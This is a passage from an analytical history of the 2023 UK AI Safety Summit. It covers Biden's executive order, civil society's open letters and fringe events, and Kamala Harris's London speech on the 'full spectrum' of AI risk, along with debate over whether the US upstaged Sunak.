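The contrast mostly matches how the two leaders talked. At the signing, Biden gave the examples of social media that keeps teenagers "glued to their device" and fraudsters who imitate a relative's voice. He also mentioned chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but not extinction or loss of control. Sunak's most striking warnings had been about catastrophe.

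The order's text supports the contrast far less well. "National security", the last of the Post's tangible problems, included the biological weapons and cyberattacks that Sunak had also warned about. The drafters had also included the evasion of human control in a legal definition and asked for the results of tests for self-replication. These dangers are among the most speculative in the debate, and the article did not mention that they were in the order. The Post did acknowledge some common ground on biosecurity, and quoted the British ambassador, Karen Pierce, praising the new measures.

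In its report of the signing, the Post again contrasted the American approach with a British summit about "long-term threats". But it also quoted the official who had discussed the threshold as calling the testing rule "primarily a forward-looking action for the next generation of models". Two days later Clifford described the summit similarly, as a meeting about next year's models.

The American order was much broader than the summit, with whole sections on workers and civil rights, which the summit's official scope left out. Gary Marcus, an AI entrepreneur and frequent critic of the industry, told the BBC that the order dealt with "both current and long-term risks" while the summit had "greatly narrowed its focus". Biden was also readier to use the law. He said less than Sunak about extreme risks, but his order required more to address them. Dragoș Tudorache, who was steering the EU's AI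 Act through the European Parliament, criticised Britain, telling the Post it made no sense to see a substantial risk from AI and "then you do nothing about it".

### Timing and revocation

An Axios reporter had written on 25 October that the release was "timed just before" Harris's trip to Britain, and the White House declined to comment. The administration had first announced its work on the order in July, a month after Sunak announced his summit. Biden reviewed the final version with his aides on 26 October, the day of Sunak's speech, in a meeting scheduled for 30 minutes that lasted 70. Jeff Zients, his chief of staff, said Biden had told staff to move quickly, but the reason he gave was the speed of the technology.

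Officials connected the order with the summit when they presented it. They wrote in their summary that Biden's actions would "support and complement" the summit, along with work by the G7, India and the United Nations. At the signing, Harris said that she would leave for Britain the next day and that American policy should "serve as a model for international action". The order itself does not mention the summit. Alex Krasodomski of Chatham House, a London think tank, told the BBC that the order mentioned it, but the reference he described is in the summary.

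None of these officials said that staff had hurried to finish the order before 1 November. That inference from the dates is reasonable, because a signed order gave Harris something definite to present. The inference later contributed to a dispute over whether Washington had meant to upstage London. But the G7 published a code of conduct for AI companies on the same day as the order, which could also explain the date.

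A year later, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported that agencies had completed on schedule every action due by then, more than one hundred in total. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to a note in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. In a further order, available from the government publisher govinfo, he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one.

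## Civil society's open letters and events

On Monday 30 October, the day Biden signed his order, more than 100 organisations and individuals told Sunak in an open letter that his summit was "a missed opportunity". Three British groups coordinated the letter: the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 unions with 5.5 million members; Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say in decisions about data and AI; and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns for privacy and free expression online. They gave the Financial Times the story first. All three were due to speak at a public forum in London the next day, according to Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*.

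### The letter to Sunak

Many of the signatories did not specialise in technology. The TUC listed union confederations from Europe and the United States, human-rights groups such as Amnesty International and Liberty, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* also highlighted two people who had held official advisory posts: Tabitha Goldstaub, former chair of the UK's AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor and former interim chair of the advisory board at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

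The letter, about 300 words long, criticised the summit's guest list and agenda. The signatories wrote that the summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI, and that the involvement of civil society had been "selective and limited". They thought the agenda was "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks. They wanted attention for people fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled for a loan because of their postcode, and for biometric surveillance and predictive policing. They also said small businesses and artists were losing out to a handful of large companies.

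The signatories connected the two complaints with their own version of the regulatory capture charge, pointing out that the companies building "frontier" systems were also trying to shape the rules. They argued that dealing with present problems would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", but did not say that extinction was impossible.

The signatories asked for a wide range of experts, and the communities most exposed to AI harms, to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at the summit and afterwards. They did not name a law, a regulator or a number of seats. Such a general demand was easy for a hundred very different organisations to sign, but it left no way to judge afterwards exactly how far Sunak had met it.

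The coordinators were sharper in the press release. Kate Bell of the TUC talked about AI deciding who gets hired and fired, and said it "shouldn't just be tech bros and politicians" who shape the technology. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group said British public bodies' use of AI was already exposing citizens to error and bias "on a massive scale". Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data objected to "narrow interests" dominating AI policy.

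Some reporters confused the letter with the press release. PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government’s AI Safety Summit* attributed the phrase "narrow interests" to the letter, which does not contain it. Verdict, a technology news site, described the signatories as "over 100 union groups and officials", leaving out the rights groups and academics. The British Safety Council, a workplace-safety charity, named the Alan Turing Institute as a signatory, although the coordinators had claimed only that individuals associated with the institute had signed.

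### The coordinators' log of coverage

The coordinators' list of the coverage they received, *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), has 49 entries: 39 online items, two news agencies (the Associated Press and Agence France-Presse) and eight broadcast entries. Because the coordinators compiled it, the list is better evidence of where the letter appeared than of how much attention it received. It also mixes news with opinion. One entry is a letter to the editor of the Financial Times, and all three from the Guardian are opinion pieces. The last Guardian piece dates from 16 November, ten days after the end of the period the list is meant to cover.

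Some of the 49 entries are repeats. The links show that ABC News, the Houston Chronicle and Industrial Equipment News all carried the same Associated Press story. Three other outlets ran a story under one shared headline, and an NBC station republished a CNBC article. Without these repeats, the 39 online items come to at most 34 different pieces. But one broadcast entry covers interviews for eight regional BBC stations, and the British Safety Council's article is missing.

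Many of the articles were mainly about something other than the letter to Sunak. Musk's name appears in six of the 39 links, and the Telecoms.com link leads to a story about the G7's code of conduct. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* is on the list but covers two other statements from the same week and does not mention the letter.

Some publications built a whole story on the letter. FE News' *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* reprinted the press release for its readers in further education. Morning Star's *AI summit is dominated by Big Tech and a ‘missed opportunity’* began with the groups' exclusion, and International Employment Lawyer wrote of a "closed-door event" held at the expense of workers' voices. The news agencies gave the letter much less space, the Associated Press in Chan's *Cutting-edge AI raises fears about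 risks to humanity* and Agence France-Presse in Lalanne's (2023) *UK prepares to host global leaders' gathering on AI*.

| Publication | Place of the letter in the article | Complaints quoted or reported from the letter or its coordinators |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Weekly | The whole story | Bias, work and exclusion |
| Verdict | The whole story | Work and exclusion, with a line on unfair lending |
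| FE News | The whole story, from the press release | Bias, work and exclusion |
| Morning Star | The whole story | Exclusion |
| International Employment Lawyer | The whole story | Exclusion, especially of workers |
| PoliticsHome | One part of a long article on doubts about the summit | Bias, work and exclusion |
| Lalanne | The last two paragraphs | Exclusion |
| Chan | One sentence | Exclusion |
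| Scientific American | Not mentioned | None |

Nine items are a small share of the log, and specialist publications are over-represented among them. Still, all eight that covered the letter included the complaint about exclusion, while fewer used the letter's examples of harm. The complaint was probably easier to report because it concerned that week's event and a journalist could state it in one sentence, whereas explaining how a lender's software discriminates takes longer.

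The agencies did report on bias, but through other sources. Chan quoted Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, on British police facial recognition that produced far more false matches for Black people, and on an algorithm that botched a school exam. He also gave two paragraphs to the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a centre-left think tank, whose economist Carsten Jung warned against letting the industry regulate itself. The IPPR got more space in the story than the letter from more than 100 signatories.

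The broadcast appearances listed in the log may have reached the most people. Connected by Data's spokespeople appeared on the BBC's six and ten o'clock television news, LBC and TalkTV, among others. The log does not record what they said or how much airtime they had. It lists 4,600 unique visitors to the letter's website, so most people who heard of the letter probably heard of it from journalists and never read it.

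### Mozilla's statement on openness

On 31 October the Mozilla Foundation published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which collected 1,821 signatures. It was about who should be able to examine, use and build on AI models. The signatories called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to believe that only tight, proprietary control could protect society from large-scale harm.

The signatories argued that publishing a model lets independent researchers study it and share the problems they find. They added that regulators can use open tools to monitor large systems, and that new companies can build on existing work without the resources of OpenAI or Google. They conceded that malicious people can abuse open models, but said the same happens with closed ones. They also warned that rushing into the wrong regulation could concentrate power in ways that hurt competition.

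The statement contained no complaint about Sunak's guests or his choice of risks. It referred to "current and future harms" together, so someone who feared a catastrophe could have signed it if they believed openness would help prevent one. Its weakness is that the signatories did not address the problem that a company can withdraw a dangerous model that runs on its own servers but can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

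The signatories came from different camps. Raji signed, as did Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, who work on harms that AI is already causing. So did LeCun and Ng, who had spent the week attacking proposals for strict regulation. Other signatories included France's digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, and the chief executive of Mistral, a French company that releases open models. Kak's institute and Mozilla had also signed Monday's letter. But LeCun's employer and Mistral, unlike the unions behind the letter to Sunak, had a commercial interest in open models.

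Scientific American connected the statement with Biden's order. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology told the magazine that the order "could have huge repercussions" for open-source AI and open science. The article focused on the danger that regulation would favour large companies, and treated bias and extinction as secondary.

### The fringe events

Campaigners, researchers and companies held so many events around the summit that Connected by Data kept a day-by-day list of them. Some organisers set out to oppose the summit and others to supplement it.

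The People's AI Summit, on 30 October, was openly hostile. Its main organiser was The Citizens, a non-profit journalism organisation. In The Citizens' *AI Experts, Civil Society, Advocates and Tech Leaders Call Out AI Safety* (2023), the group called the event an "antidote" to Sunak's meeting and named four areas of risk that the government was neglecting:

- privacy and online safety
- jobs and monopoly power
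- elections and disinformation
- discrimination

Its demands were more specific than the letter's. The organisers wanted governments to break up monopolies, regulate for privacy and safety, and oversee companies aggressively to prevent discrimination. They also wanted platforms to take emergency measures against AI-generated disinformation before the 2024 elections.

Cori Crider of Foxglove, a legal campaign group, explained why monopoly belonged on a list of AI harms. In 2022, a coroner had found that posts Instagram's algorithm showed to Molly Russell, a British teenager, contributed to her death. Crider argued that a company with real competitors would lose customers after such a finding, but that Meta could ignore users and regulators because Instagram's users had few other places to go. She wanted Sunak to protect a digital markets bill, then before Parliament, from lobbyists trying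 to weaken it.

Crider's case made the complaint about present harms much more concrete, with a victim, a mechanism and a bill that Parliament could pass. But it concerned a social network's recommendation algorithm, a different technology from the general-purpose models on the summit's agenda. British officials could reasonably answer that they were already dealing with it elsewhere, though Crider argued that they were not doing so forcefully enough.

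The journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa supported the People's AI Summit with a statement that applied the government's language of existential risk to a present harm. "We face existential threats from AI in real time," she said, referring to the threat that runaway social media algorithms pose to democracy. Gale Hurd, a producer of *The Terminator*, called for enforceable safety rules. The organisers also urged reporters to ask hard questions about privacy, democracy and economic security and not to grade the summit "on a curve". Luminate, a foundation that funds work on technology and democracy, offered reporters the slogan "Frontline, not frontier" for the same purpose in its media briefing *Addressing AI Safety immediately* (2023).

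The AI Fringe was friendlier to the government. It ran from 30 October to 3 November, mainly at the British Library. In its own report, AI Fringe (2023) said it aimed to complement the official summit and extend the discussion beyond frontier AI. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, gave the opening speech. Nick Clegg of Meta took part in a public conversation, and Matt Clifford joined a panel on the last day. Other sessions covered creative work, jobs, elections, bias in the law and AI in biotechnology.

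The Citizens had complained that the competition regulator was absent from Bletchley Park. The regulator's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, spoke at the British Library on the summit's opening day.

Connected by Data used the Fringe to try out the kind of participation it had asked for in the letter. It brought together 11 members of the public as the People's Panel on AI. They attended the main sessions, discussed what they had heard and agreed seven recommendations. On Friday they presented their verdict on the week. Connected by Data called them representative, though 11 people can only roughly reflect a country. The panel showed that ordinary people could follow the debate closely enough within a week to make proposals. It had no formal connection to the Bletchley Park summit, and no government had to respond to its recommendations.

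The letter's coordinators also spoke at the AI and Society Forum, held on 31 October at the Wellcome Collection in London. Connected by Data ran a workshop there on an alternative agenda for the Bletchley Park summit. Tania Duarte, who runs an AI literacy organisation, told PoliticsHome that one participant had joked that the government might as well have held the summit in a prison, because the guests were "already discussing the crimes that they're going to commit".

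The Existential Risk Observatory, by contrast, tries to make the public more aware of threats to human survival. It held its own talks on 31 October, after another event a few weeks earlier. Bengio and others had signed an open letter calling for an international treaty on AI safety, according to Content Engine's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty*. The letter's supporters cited a poll in nine countries in which most people shared experts' concerns about controlling future AI systems and about cyberattacks and bioweapons. Organisations outside government and business were campaigning on extreme risks too, even though reporters tended to use "civil society" for the groups concerned with present harms.

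### How reporters covered the events

The events gave reporters more ideas than the letter did, but no single sentence to quote. *Britain's AI Summit*, published by the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site Context, gave these ideas the most space. One section reported the People's AI Summit's case against self-regulation. Another reported that Rich Wilson of the Iswe Foundation had suggested at the AI Fringe that people chosen by lottery could make better AI policy than politicians. Linda Bonyo, the founder of the Kenya-based Lawyers Hub, warned against treating the Global South as one place, since the effects of AI differ between India, Brazil and African countries. The letter's coordinators had not raised either point.

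Context did not mention the Existential Risk Observatory's talks or the People's Panel, although the panel's members were trying out something close to Wilson's idea that week.

PoliticsHome's *AI Experts Find Rishi Sunak And Elon Musk Interview "Depressing"* reported that people from the AI Fringe and the AI and Society Forum criticised Sunak's plan to interview Musk. Duarte and Wilson both talked about democracy and private power, but the headline was about a celebrity interview. The article also cited a poll that supported the letter's first complaint, in which 55 per cent of the British public thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy.

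These few articles suggest that the letter was covered more widely than the events, though in less depth. Journalists could mention a letter to the prime minister, with Amnesty and the TUC among the signatories, in any preview of the summit with little extra reporting. To use a panel discussion, they had to attend it or speak to someone who had, and then decide which of its many arguments was news.

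### The groups inside Bletchley Park

Some of the summit's critics also attended it. On the first day, seven organisations and five individuals who had taken part issued a joint statement, which the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, published as *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). The signatories included the AI Now Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Raji. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, also signed.

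The participants acknowledged that frontier models might have motivated the summit but said that existing systems were "already having significant harmful impacts" on people's rights and daily lives. They called on governments to enforce current laws and pass new ones that would require independent testing at every stage of development and use, make someone legally liable when a system causes harm, and let regulators impose penalties. They argued that voluntary promises were not enough and that safety rules could help innovation, as they had in the car and aerospace industries.

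The participants also set out three priorities for any new institute. Researchers should examine AI where people use it, as well as in laboratories. Their work should be independent of the industry. And governments should not delay rules on transparency and testing to wait for more research, since the participants thought the evidence for those rules was already sufficient.

Like the signatories of Monday's letter, the participants saw action on present harms as preparation for future ones. Their version is more persuasive because they named the institutions they meant. A regulator with the power to demand tests and punish companies would be useful against both a biased hiring program and a model that helped someone make a weapon. But staff who audit hiring software would not know how to test a model for biological dangers, so governments would still need specialists of the kind Sunak was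 recruiting.

Like Sunak, the participants spoke of companies "marking their own homework", so a headline with that phrase could have described his position or theirs. He had used it to argue for government testers, while they concluded that the tests should be compulsory and the testers independent of industry.

The participants acknowledged that their statement contained "the perspectives of a limited few", because only a small subset of the groups working on AI had been invited. They asked for more voices from outside rich countries.

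Kak, who leads the AI Now Institute, attended both days. According to the institute, she was one of three civil-society representatives taking part on the second. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (Kak, 2023), she warned government leaders and company executives that a few firms could gain even more control over the economy and social institutions. She praised the companies' commitments to testing before release, but in a press interview that the institute republished, she spoke of "a complete industry capture of this conversation".

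Other critics wanted a different starting point. Chinasa Okolo of the Brookings Institution, who attended, told Scientific American that the main discussions left out data labellers, who prepare material for training AI models. Margaret Mitchell, who did not attend, distrusted the language of risk, partly because so many companies had readily accepted it. She thought that listing what might go wrong with a technology could help companies at people's expense, and that governments should begin with people's rights and ask how to protect them. On that view, moving bias higher up the summit's list of risks would not have been enough.

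Britain's national academies were more conciliatory. In *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*, published by the British Academy, they called for action on both AI's immediate effects on people's lives and longer-term concerns about existential risk. They also called for help from the humanities and social sciences as well as engineering.

### The government's answer on representation

Before the summit, the UK government insisted that the event would have the right mix of people from government, academia, civil society and business, according to Chan. Afterwards, the government reported about 150 participants and an "open, interdisciplinary conversation" on the first day. It added that officials had talked to a broader group beforehand at events with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the industry body techUK. Connected by Data counted 24 such events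 in the official summary. In a statement to the UK Parliament, ministers again listed civil society among those they had brought together.

The guest list partly supports this answer, since the bodies under "academia and civil society" outnumbered those from industry. But the UK government's heading covered organisations as different as the Algorithmic Justice League, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state-funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and Cohere for AI, a company's research arm. The comparison therefore overstates how many guests could speak for people whom AI had harmed. Unions, which were central to the TUC's complaint, did not appear in the government's descriptions of the participants.

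Some critics thought officials had listened a little before the letter appeared. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told PoliticsHome that the original plan was "very much about existential risk and biosecurity", and that the government had widened it over the summer to include misinformation. Jack Stilgoe, a professor at University College London, also saw "some listening" and told PoliticsHome that officials had responded to early concerns about a narrow range of interests, though they had drawn up the agenda and invitations very quickly.

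The government did not offer the signatories the "equal seat" they had asked for, and their complaint soon received less space in news coverage. Computer Weekly had devoted a whole article to the letter before the summit. In a later review, it summarised the complaint as the concern of "some" and placed it after positive comments from officials and industry representatives.

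## Kamala Harris's speech at the US embassy

On the summit's opening day, Kamala Harris gave a speech on AI at the American embassy in London, about 50 miles south of Bletchley Park. She spoke for 15 minutes to around 250 people, including the former prime minister Theresa May, according to the notes one journalist took for the rest of the press (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023, *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*). Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, attended the summit that day, and Harris attended the next day.

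### Four things that "feel existential"

Harris addressed the extreme dangers first. In the transcript, *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she spends only a few sentences on cyberattacks and bioweapons, calling these threats profound and saying that they demand global action.

Other threats, she said, were already causing harm, and to many people they "also feel existential". She gave four examples, each ending in a question:

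- An elderly man loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm. Is that not existential for him?
- An abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfake photographs. Is that not existential for her?
- A young father goes to prison for something he didn't do, because of biased facial recognition. Is that not existential for his family?
- People around the world can't tell fact from fiction because of a flood of AI-enabled falsehoods. Is that not existential for democracy?

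Harris then proposed that a definition of AI safety must cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities and institutions. The text her staff released beforehand said that "we must" address all of it. At the podium she added "I offer that", which made the statement sound more like a suggestion to her hosts.

Harris accepted that extinction was a danger and asked for the same urgency about other harms. She thereby avoided a weakness in many complaints about extinction talk. The groups that wrote to Sunak on Monday, for example, had called such talk speculation, which invited an argument about how likely extinction was. It would also have been hard for her to dismiss bioweapons two days after Biden signed an order with many measures against them. Campaigners had struggled to get their own cases into brief news stories, but Harris's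 examples were short enough for a reporter to fit any one of them into a sentence.

Harris was also answering a view held by some prominent scientists. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) quotes Geoffrey Hinton telling CNN that Timnit Gebru's concerns about AI were not "existentially serious" in the way his own were. According to the same paper, people usually distinguish existential from social risks by how widely the harm spreads and how severe it is. Harris judged severity from the victim's perspective. White House officials told reporters that she often asks "existential to whom?", and for an innocent man in prison, the harm is about as severe as it can be.

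Harris used "existential" for both the end of humanity and the ruin of one person's life, which obscures the difference in scope. Each is terrible, but a government with a limited budget has to consider how many people a danger could affect and how likely it is, and using one word for the two doesn't help it judge either. Someone who fears human extinction might find it strange to hear the loss of a health plan described in the same way.

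Harris had already used "existential" loosely for large-scale harms, applying it to bioweapons that could endanger "the lives of millions", which is a catastrophic risk but not necessarily an existential one.

Harris's four cases also have different causes. The health plan's software makes a mistake, so the patient needs a way to appeal to a human being. The abusive partner's software does what he wants, so the woman needs the police and the courts. Disinformation best fits the word "existential" because it affects whole societies, and a country whose citizens can't agree on basic facts may handle every other emergency worse.

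### Whose definition was new

Harris was challenging a common use of the term "AI safety". According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), people often define the field, explicitly or implicitly, as exclusively or primarily about catastrophic harms from future systems. British officials defined it broadly and narrowed only the agenda for the meeting. Harris and Sunak's officials therefore disagreed less about what "safety" means than about which parts of it deserved world leaders' time.

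A broad definition doesn't settle that disagreement. Harris said that "we must manage all these dangers", but she didn't say which should come first or how to divide effort among them.

Some Democrats in Congress had asked for this kind of language. On 31 October Senator Ed Markey and Representative Sara Jacobs wrote to Harris about existing harms to workers, consumers and marginalised communities. They urged her to promote "an inclusive definition of AI safety" at the summit, and praised the British government for including a roundtable on risks to society (Markey and Jacobs, 2023). Their letter probably didn't inspire the speech, since a White House official was already briefing journalists on the speech's argument that day. Stickings's preview for the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, *Kamala Harris to urge AI summit to look beyond doomsday risks*, used the words "full spectrum of risks"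 in its first sentence.

### What she announced

Harris brought four main initiatives to London, which staff described in the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023).

The Commerce Department would set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, the standards agency that Biden had already asked for guidance on testing. The institute's staff would evaluate models for dangerous capabilities and write technical guidance for regulators on labelling AI-generated content, protecting privacy and reducing discrimination by algorithms. They would also share information with the institute that Sunak was planning.

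The White House budget office published draft guidance on the government's use of AI and invited public comment, the first step in carrying out an instruction in Monday's executive order. Agencies would have to offer a way to appeal, as the order had called for, and also assess the impact of their AI systems and consult the public. The draft covered areas including health, education, policing, immigration and welfare benefits.

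The United States had issued a declaration of principles for military AI in February, including legal reviews of weapons and compliance with the laws of war. Harris announced that 30 other countries had endorsed it. These included Britain, France, Germany and Japan, but not China, India or Russia.

Ten philanthropic organisations, including the Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla foundations, committed a total of more than $200 million to democracy and rights, AI in the public interest, workers, accountability and international rules.

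The institute was the only one of the four announcements that clearly covered both ends of Harris's spectrum. The draft guidance and the foundations' money were mainly for present harms, and the military principles fit neither category easily. Taken alone, the announcements suggest that she cared much more about the four cases than about bioweapons, which is a little unfair because the order she was there to promote had already put its strictest duties on the developers of the most powerful models.

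None of the initiatives was a law, and Harris said that more was needed. She called the voluntary promises that 15 AI companies had made to the White House "an initial step". She said that without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers, their communities and democracy. Sunak had just told the Royal Society that he would not rush to regulate, so he and Harris differed on regulation as well as on the dangers of AI.

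### How the story changed in a day

The Independent published two versions of an agency story about the speech. The first, *Vice president Harris sets out measures to limit risk* (Hughes, 2023), appeared at 9.22 in the morning, before Harris had spoken, and had "‘existential’ AI threat" in its headline. The later version, *Vice president Harris sets out measures to tackle ‘full spectrum’ of AI risks*, replaced "existential", which Harris was trying to redefine, with "full spectrum", the phrase she wanted to use instead.

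The two articles were more alike than their headlines. Hughes had reported Harris's concern about bias, discrimination and disinformation in his second paragraph, so readers of the whole story learned about both kinds of risk. Anyone who saw only the morning headline would have thought she had come to talk about extinction. "Full spectrum" had been in print since the day before, so editors could have used it in the morning headline. They may have thought "existential" was the stronger word for readers who had not yet heard the speech.

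Harris's aides had good reason to be happy with the American headlines, four of which staff circulated that evening in the White House's *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision*. The New York Times adopted almost all of her argument in its headline, "Existential Harm From A.I.? It's Already Here, Says Harris". The Hill's headline, "Harris unveils steps to curb AI risk", didn't specify which risk. The White House chose these headlines, so they can't show what most papers printed.

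Bloomberg's *Kamala Harris Will Lay Out AI Strategy in London Speech* (2023) opened with protecting consumers. *Nations pledge to work together to contain catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, an Associated Press report on the summit published by PBS, reported that Harris urged Britain and other countries to go further and faster.

Politico treated the speech mainly as a contest between two governments. Eugene Daniels and Vincent Manancourt began their report with "Kamala just showed Rishi who's boss". They called the speech "a raw show of U.S. power" and "a gentle rebuke" to a summit with a "laser focus" on risks that had not yet materialised. Matt Clifford gave them his usual reply about short-term and long-term risks. The article survives in full as *Kamala Harris seizes agenda as Rishi Sunak’s AI summit kicks off* (2024), reissued by the Tech Oversight Project, an American campaign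 group, to support Harris's run for president. In 2023 the group had organised a letter thanking her for the speech.

Daniels and Manancourt gave the rebuke considerable attention but did not mention any of the four cases. Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum" of AI* (2023) and The Independent's later story both included the health plan, the fake photographs and the disinformation, but left out the jailed father, the only one of the four in which Harris used the word "biased".

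All four cases did appear in The Spectator, whose writers thought the speech was terrible. Gray, in *Kamala Harris’s brain-dead AI plan*, mocked it before she delivered it. The next day Colwell, in *Kamala Harris doesn’t get AI*, called it "14 minutes of waffle". He also argued that people already lose their health cover by mistake, are wrongly imprisoned and spread lies without AI, and that the technology is supposed to make up for human error.

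Colwell was right that a harm involving AI might have happened without it. Showing that an algorithm makes things worse requires comparing its mistakes with those of the clerk or police officer it replaces, and Harris did not make that comparison. His objection is weaker for the deepfakes, because a man who had no intimate photographs of his partner can now make convincing ones without the considerable skill this used to take.

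Colwell also predicted that AI would become a partisan issue. He put Musk and Dominic Cummings, once Boris Johnson's chief adviser, in a camp that thought AI might kill everyone, and Harris and Nick Clegg of Meta in a camp that thought this fear was a cover for real problems such as bias. But Harris had called bioweapons a profound threat and wanted legislation, while Clegg had compared the alarm over AI to a moral panic. Colwell had placed the American right in the first camp, but in February 2025 the Republican vice-president, J.D. Vance, told the Paris summit that he was not there "to talk about AI safety" but about AI opportunity, as TVC News reported.

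The conservative Washington Examiner (2023) focused on Harris's career and gave little attention to the danger of AI. It presented the trip as a chance to improve her standing before the 2024 election, and cited a September poll in which 36% of respondents approved of her and 56% disapproved. The Republican National Committee had shared a clip of her remarks on disinformation and the climate.

### Was it counterprogramming?

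Reuters reported that some British executives and politicians suspected Washington of holding a rival event at the same time as Sunak's summit to draw attention away from it. Two sources told the agency that Harris had also invited research groups to a closed-door event at the embassy that Wednesday, so some guests might have to leave Bletchley Park early. Sachin Dev Duggal, the founder of a London AI company, said it was "a huge issue" that undermined the summit's core focus. A source in Britain's technology department was calmer about the American "policy blitz" but added, "We would obviously prefer it if guests didn't leave early." Reuters did not report how many guests left early.

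The White House announced the speech on 26 October, the day Sunak spoke at the Royal Society, in *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen* (Allen, 2023). Allen gave the date and city, and said Harris would advocate for civil rights, labour rights, privacy and the inclusion of civil society. Downing Street therefore had six days' public notice of the clash and the likely theme.

Officials were open about what they wanted from Harris's speech. Their briefing notes said that she would "re-assert US global leadership on AI" and use her visit to Britain to draw attention to harms "happening here and now". Aides told Politico that they wanted the American approach to be a blueprint for every country, including Britain. Harris gave the speech away from the summit "to allow for more press attention", according to Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023),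 and her team was pleased with the attention it received.

Several officials told Politico that Harris had pushed colleagues to make sure she would have announcements to make and a finished executive order to promote. One said she had asked in June for a timetable that would get the order done "as fast as possible". Officials in Washington had attributed the hurry to the speed of the technology, but these accounts make it much more likely that the London trip was also a reason.

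Anand Menon, who directs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the United States had "definitely cut across the summit". He called the timing insensitive, because Sunak was trying to show the world that Britain was in the lead. The new American institute was the most awkward part, because Sunak had promised the world's first AI safety institute a week earlier.

Sunak denied that anyone had upstaged him. "I think actually the opposite," he told Politico's podcast, adding that he was "really pleased" the Americans had chosen that moment. When Harris came to Downing Street a few hours after her speech, he called it "incredibly significant", according to the transcript, *Remarks by the Vice President Prior to a Meeting* (2023). A source in his office told The Independent that the speech was "all part of it".

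A host has little to gain from complaining about his most important guest, so these compliments prove very little. More usefully, a British official told Bloomberg that the Americans had informed Britain about their institute months before and had planned the announcement to coincide with the summit. If so, when Sunak made his promise, he already knew that a second institute was coming.

Harris also tried to change the summit from the inside. Her office had helped get civil-society leaders invited, according to an unnamed source in the Washington Post article that ITPro Today republished. This makes it less likely that she planned to spoil the meeting. On balance, the Americans deliberately competed for attention, but they also wanted to broaden the subject. The British government knew about at least part of the American plan, and nothing that officials said suggests they wanted Sunak to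 fail.

### The same message at Bletchley Park

Harris had a small success in Downing Street's account of Wednesday's meeting. The UK government's *PM meeting with US Vice President Kamala Harris* (2023) states that the two leaders discussed the risks of frontier AI, "including issues like bias and disinformation". Sunak's staff had previously tended to leave these issues to other forums.

Harris repeated her argument at the summit on Thursday. According to the White House, she planned to tell other leaders to stop lenders, landlords and doctors from using discriminatory algorithms, and to tell companies to put customers' wellbeing before profit. The sessions were closed to the press. Green (2023), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023*, reported that Harris believed afterwards that the "full spectrum" message had been well received. As she arrived, she had told reporters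 that the summit would make a difference, but she did not answer when one asked whether AI would "exterminate us".

Two attendees remembered the discussions differently. In Axios' *The post-UK AI summit world* (2023), Max Tegmark said there was "none of the usual squabbling" over immediate and existential harms, because everyone had treated both as important from the start. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, was in the final closed session with Harris and Sunak. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (2023), he wrote that delegates disagreed about how broad the agenda should be. Some urged the others not to lose sight of bias, disinformation and lost jobs while they worked on catastrophic risks that might seem more abstract. He added that few denied these problems mattered, but there was plenty of debate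 about what to do. His account is more convincing because people can agree that two problems are important and still argue over which gets the time.

### Later verdicts on the upstaging

A few days later, Nover concluded in GZERO Media's *Did the US steal the UK’s AI thunder?* that it had, to some extent. He credited Biden's order rather than Harris's speech, because the order "gave people something more to pore over" than the Bletchley Declaration did. He also quoted Dev Saxena of the consultancy Eurasia Group, who praised Downing Street for "a great event" but called the order the most detailed set of AI policies the White House had ever produced.

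In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, written for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, Gill (2023) thought that Sunak had done well in the circumstances. He wrote that America's assertiveness beforehand could have made Britain look lightweight, but that the summit had produced about as much as anyone could have expected. He was less sure that this success would last, because other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's hopes of leadership and might not do so again.

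Ciaran Martin rejected the idea of upstaging altogether. In his essay for the Blavatnik School of Government, he blamed it on British pessimism and suggested that a more optimistic country would have seen a smaller power's initiative "acting as a forcing function for the world's superpower". He also thought Harris had balanced remote and practical dangers "a little more deftly" than Sunak. Cuéllar, too, believed the summit had pushed other governments to act faster, and counted Biden's order among the results, though his organisation had helped the British with parts of the summit, which gave him some reason to view its influence favourably.

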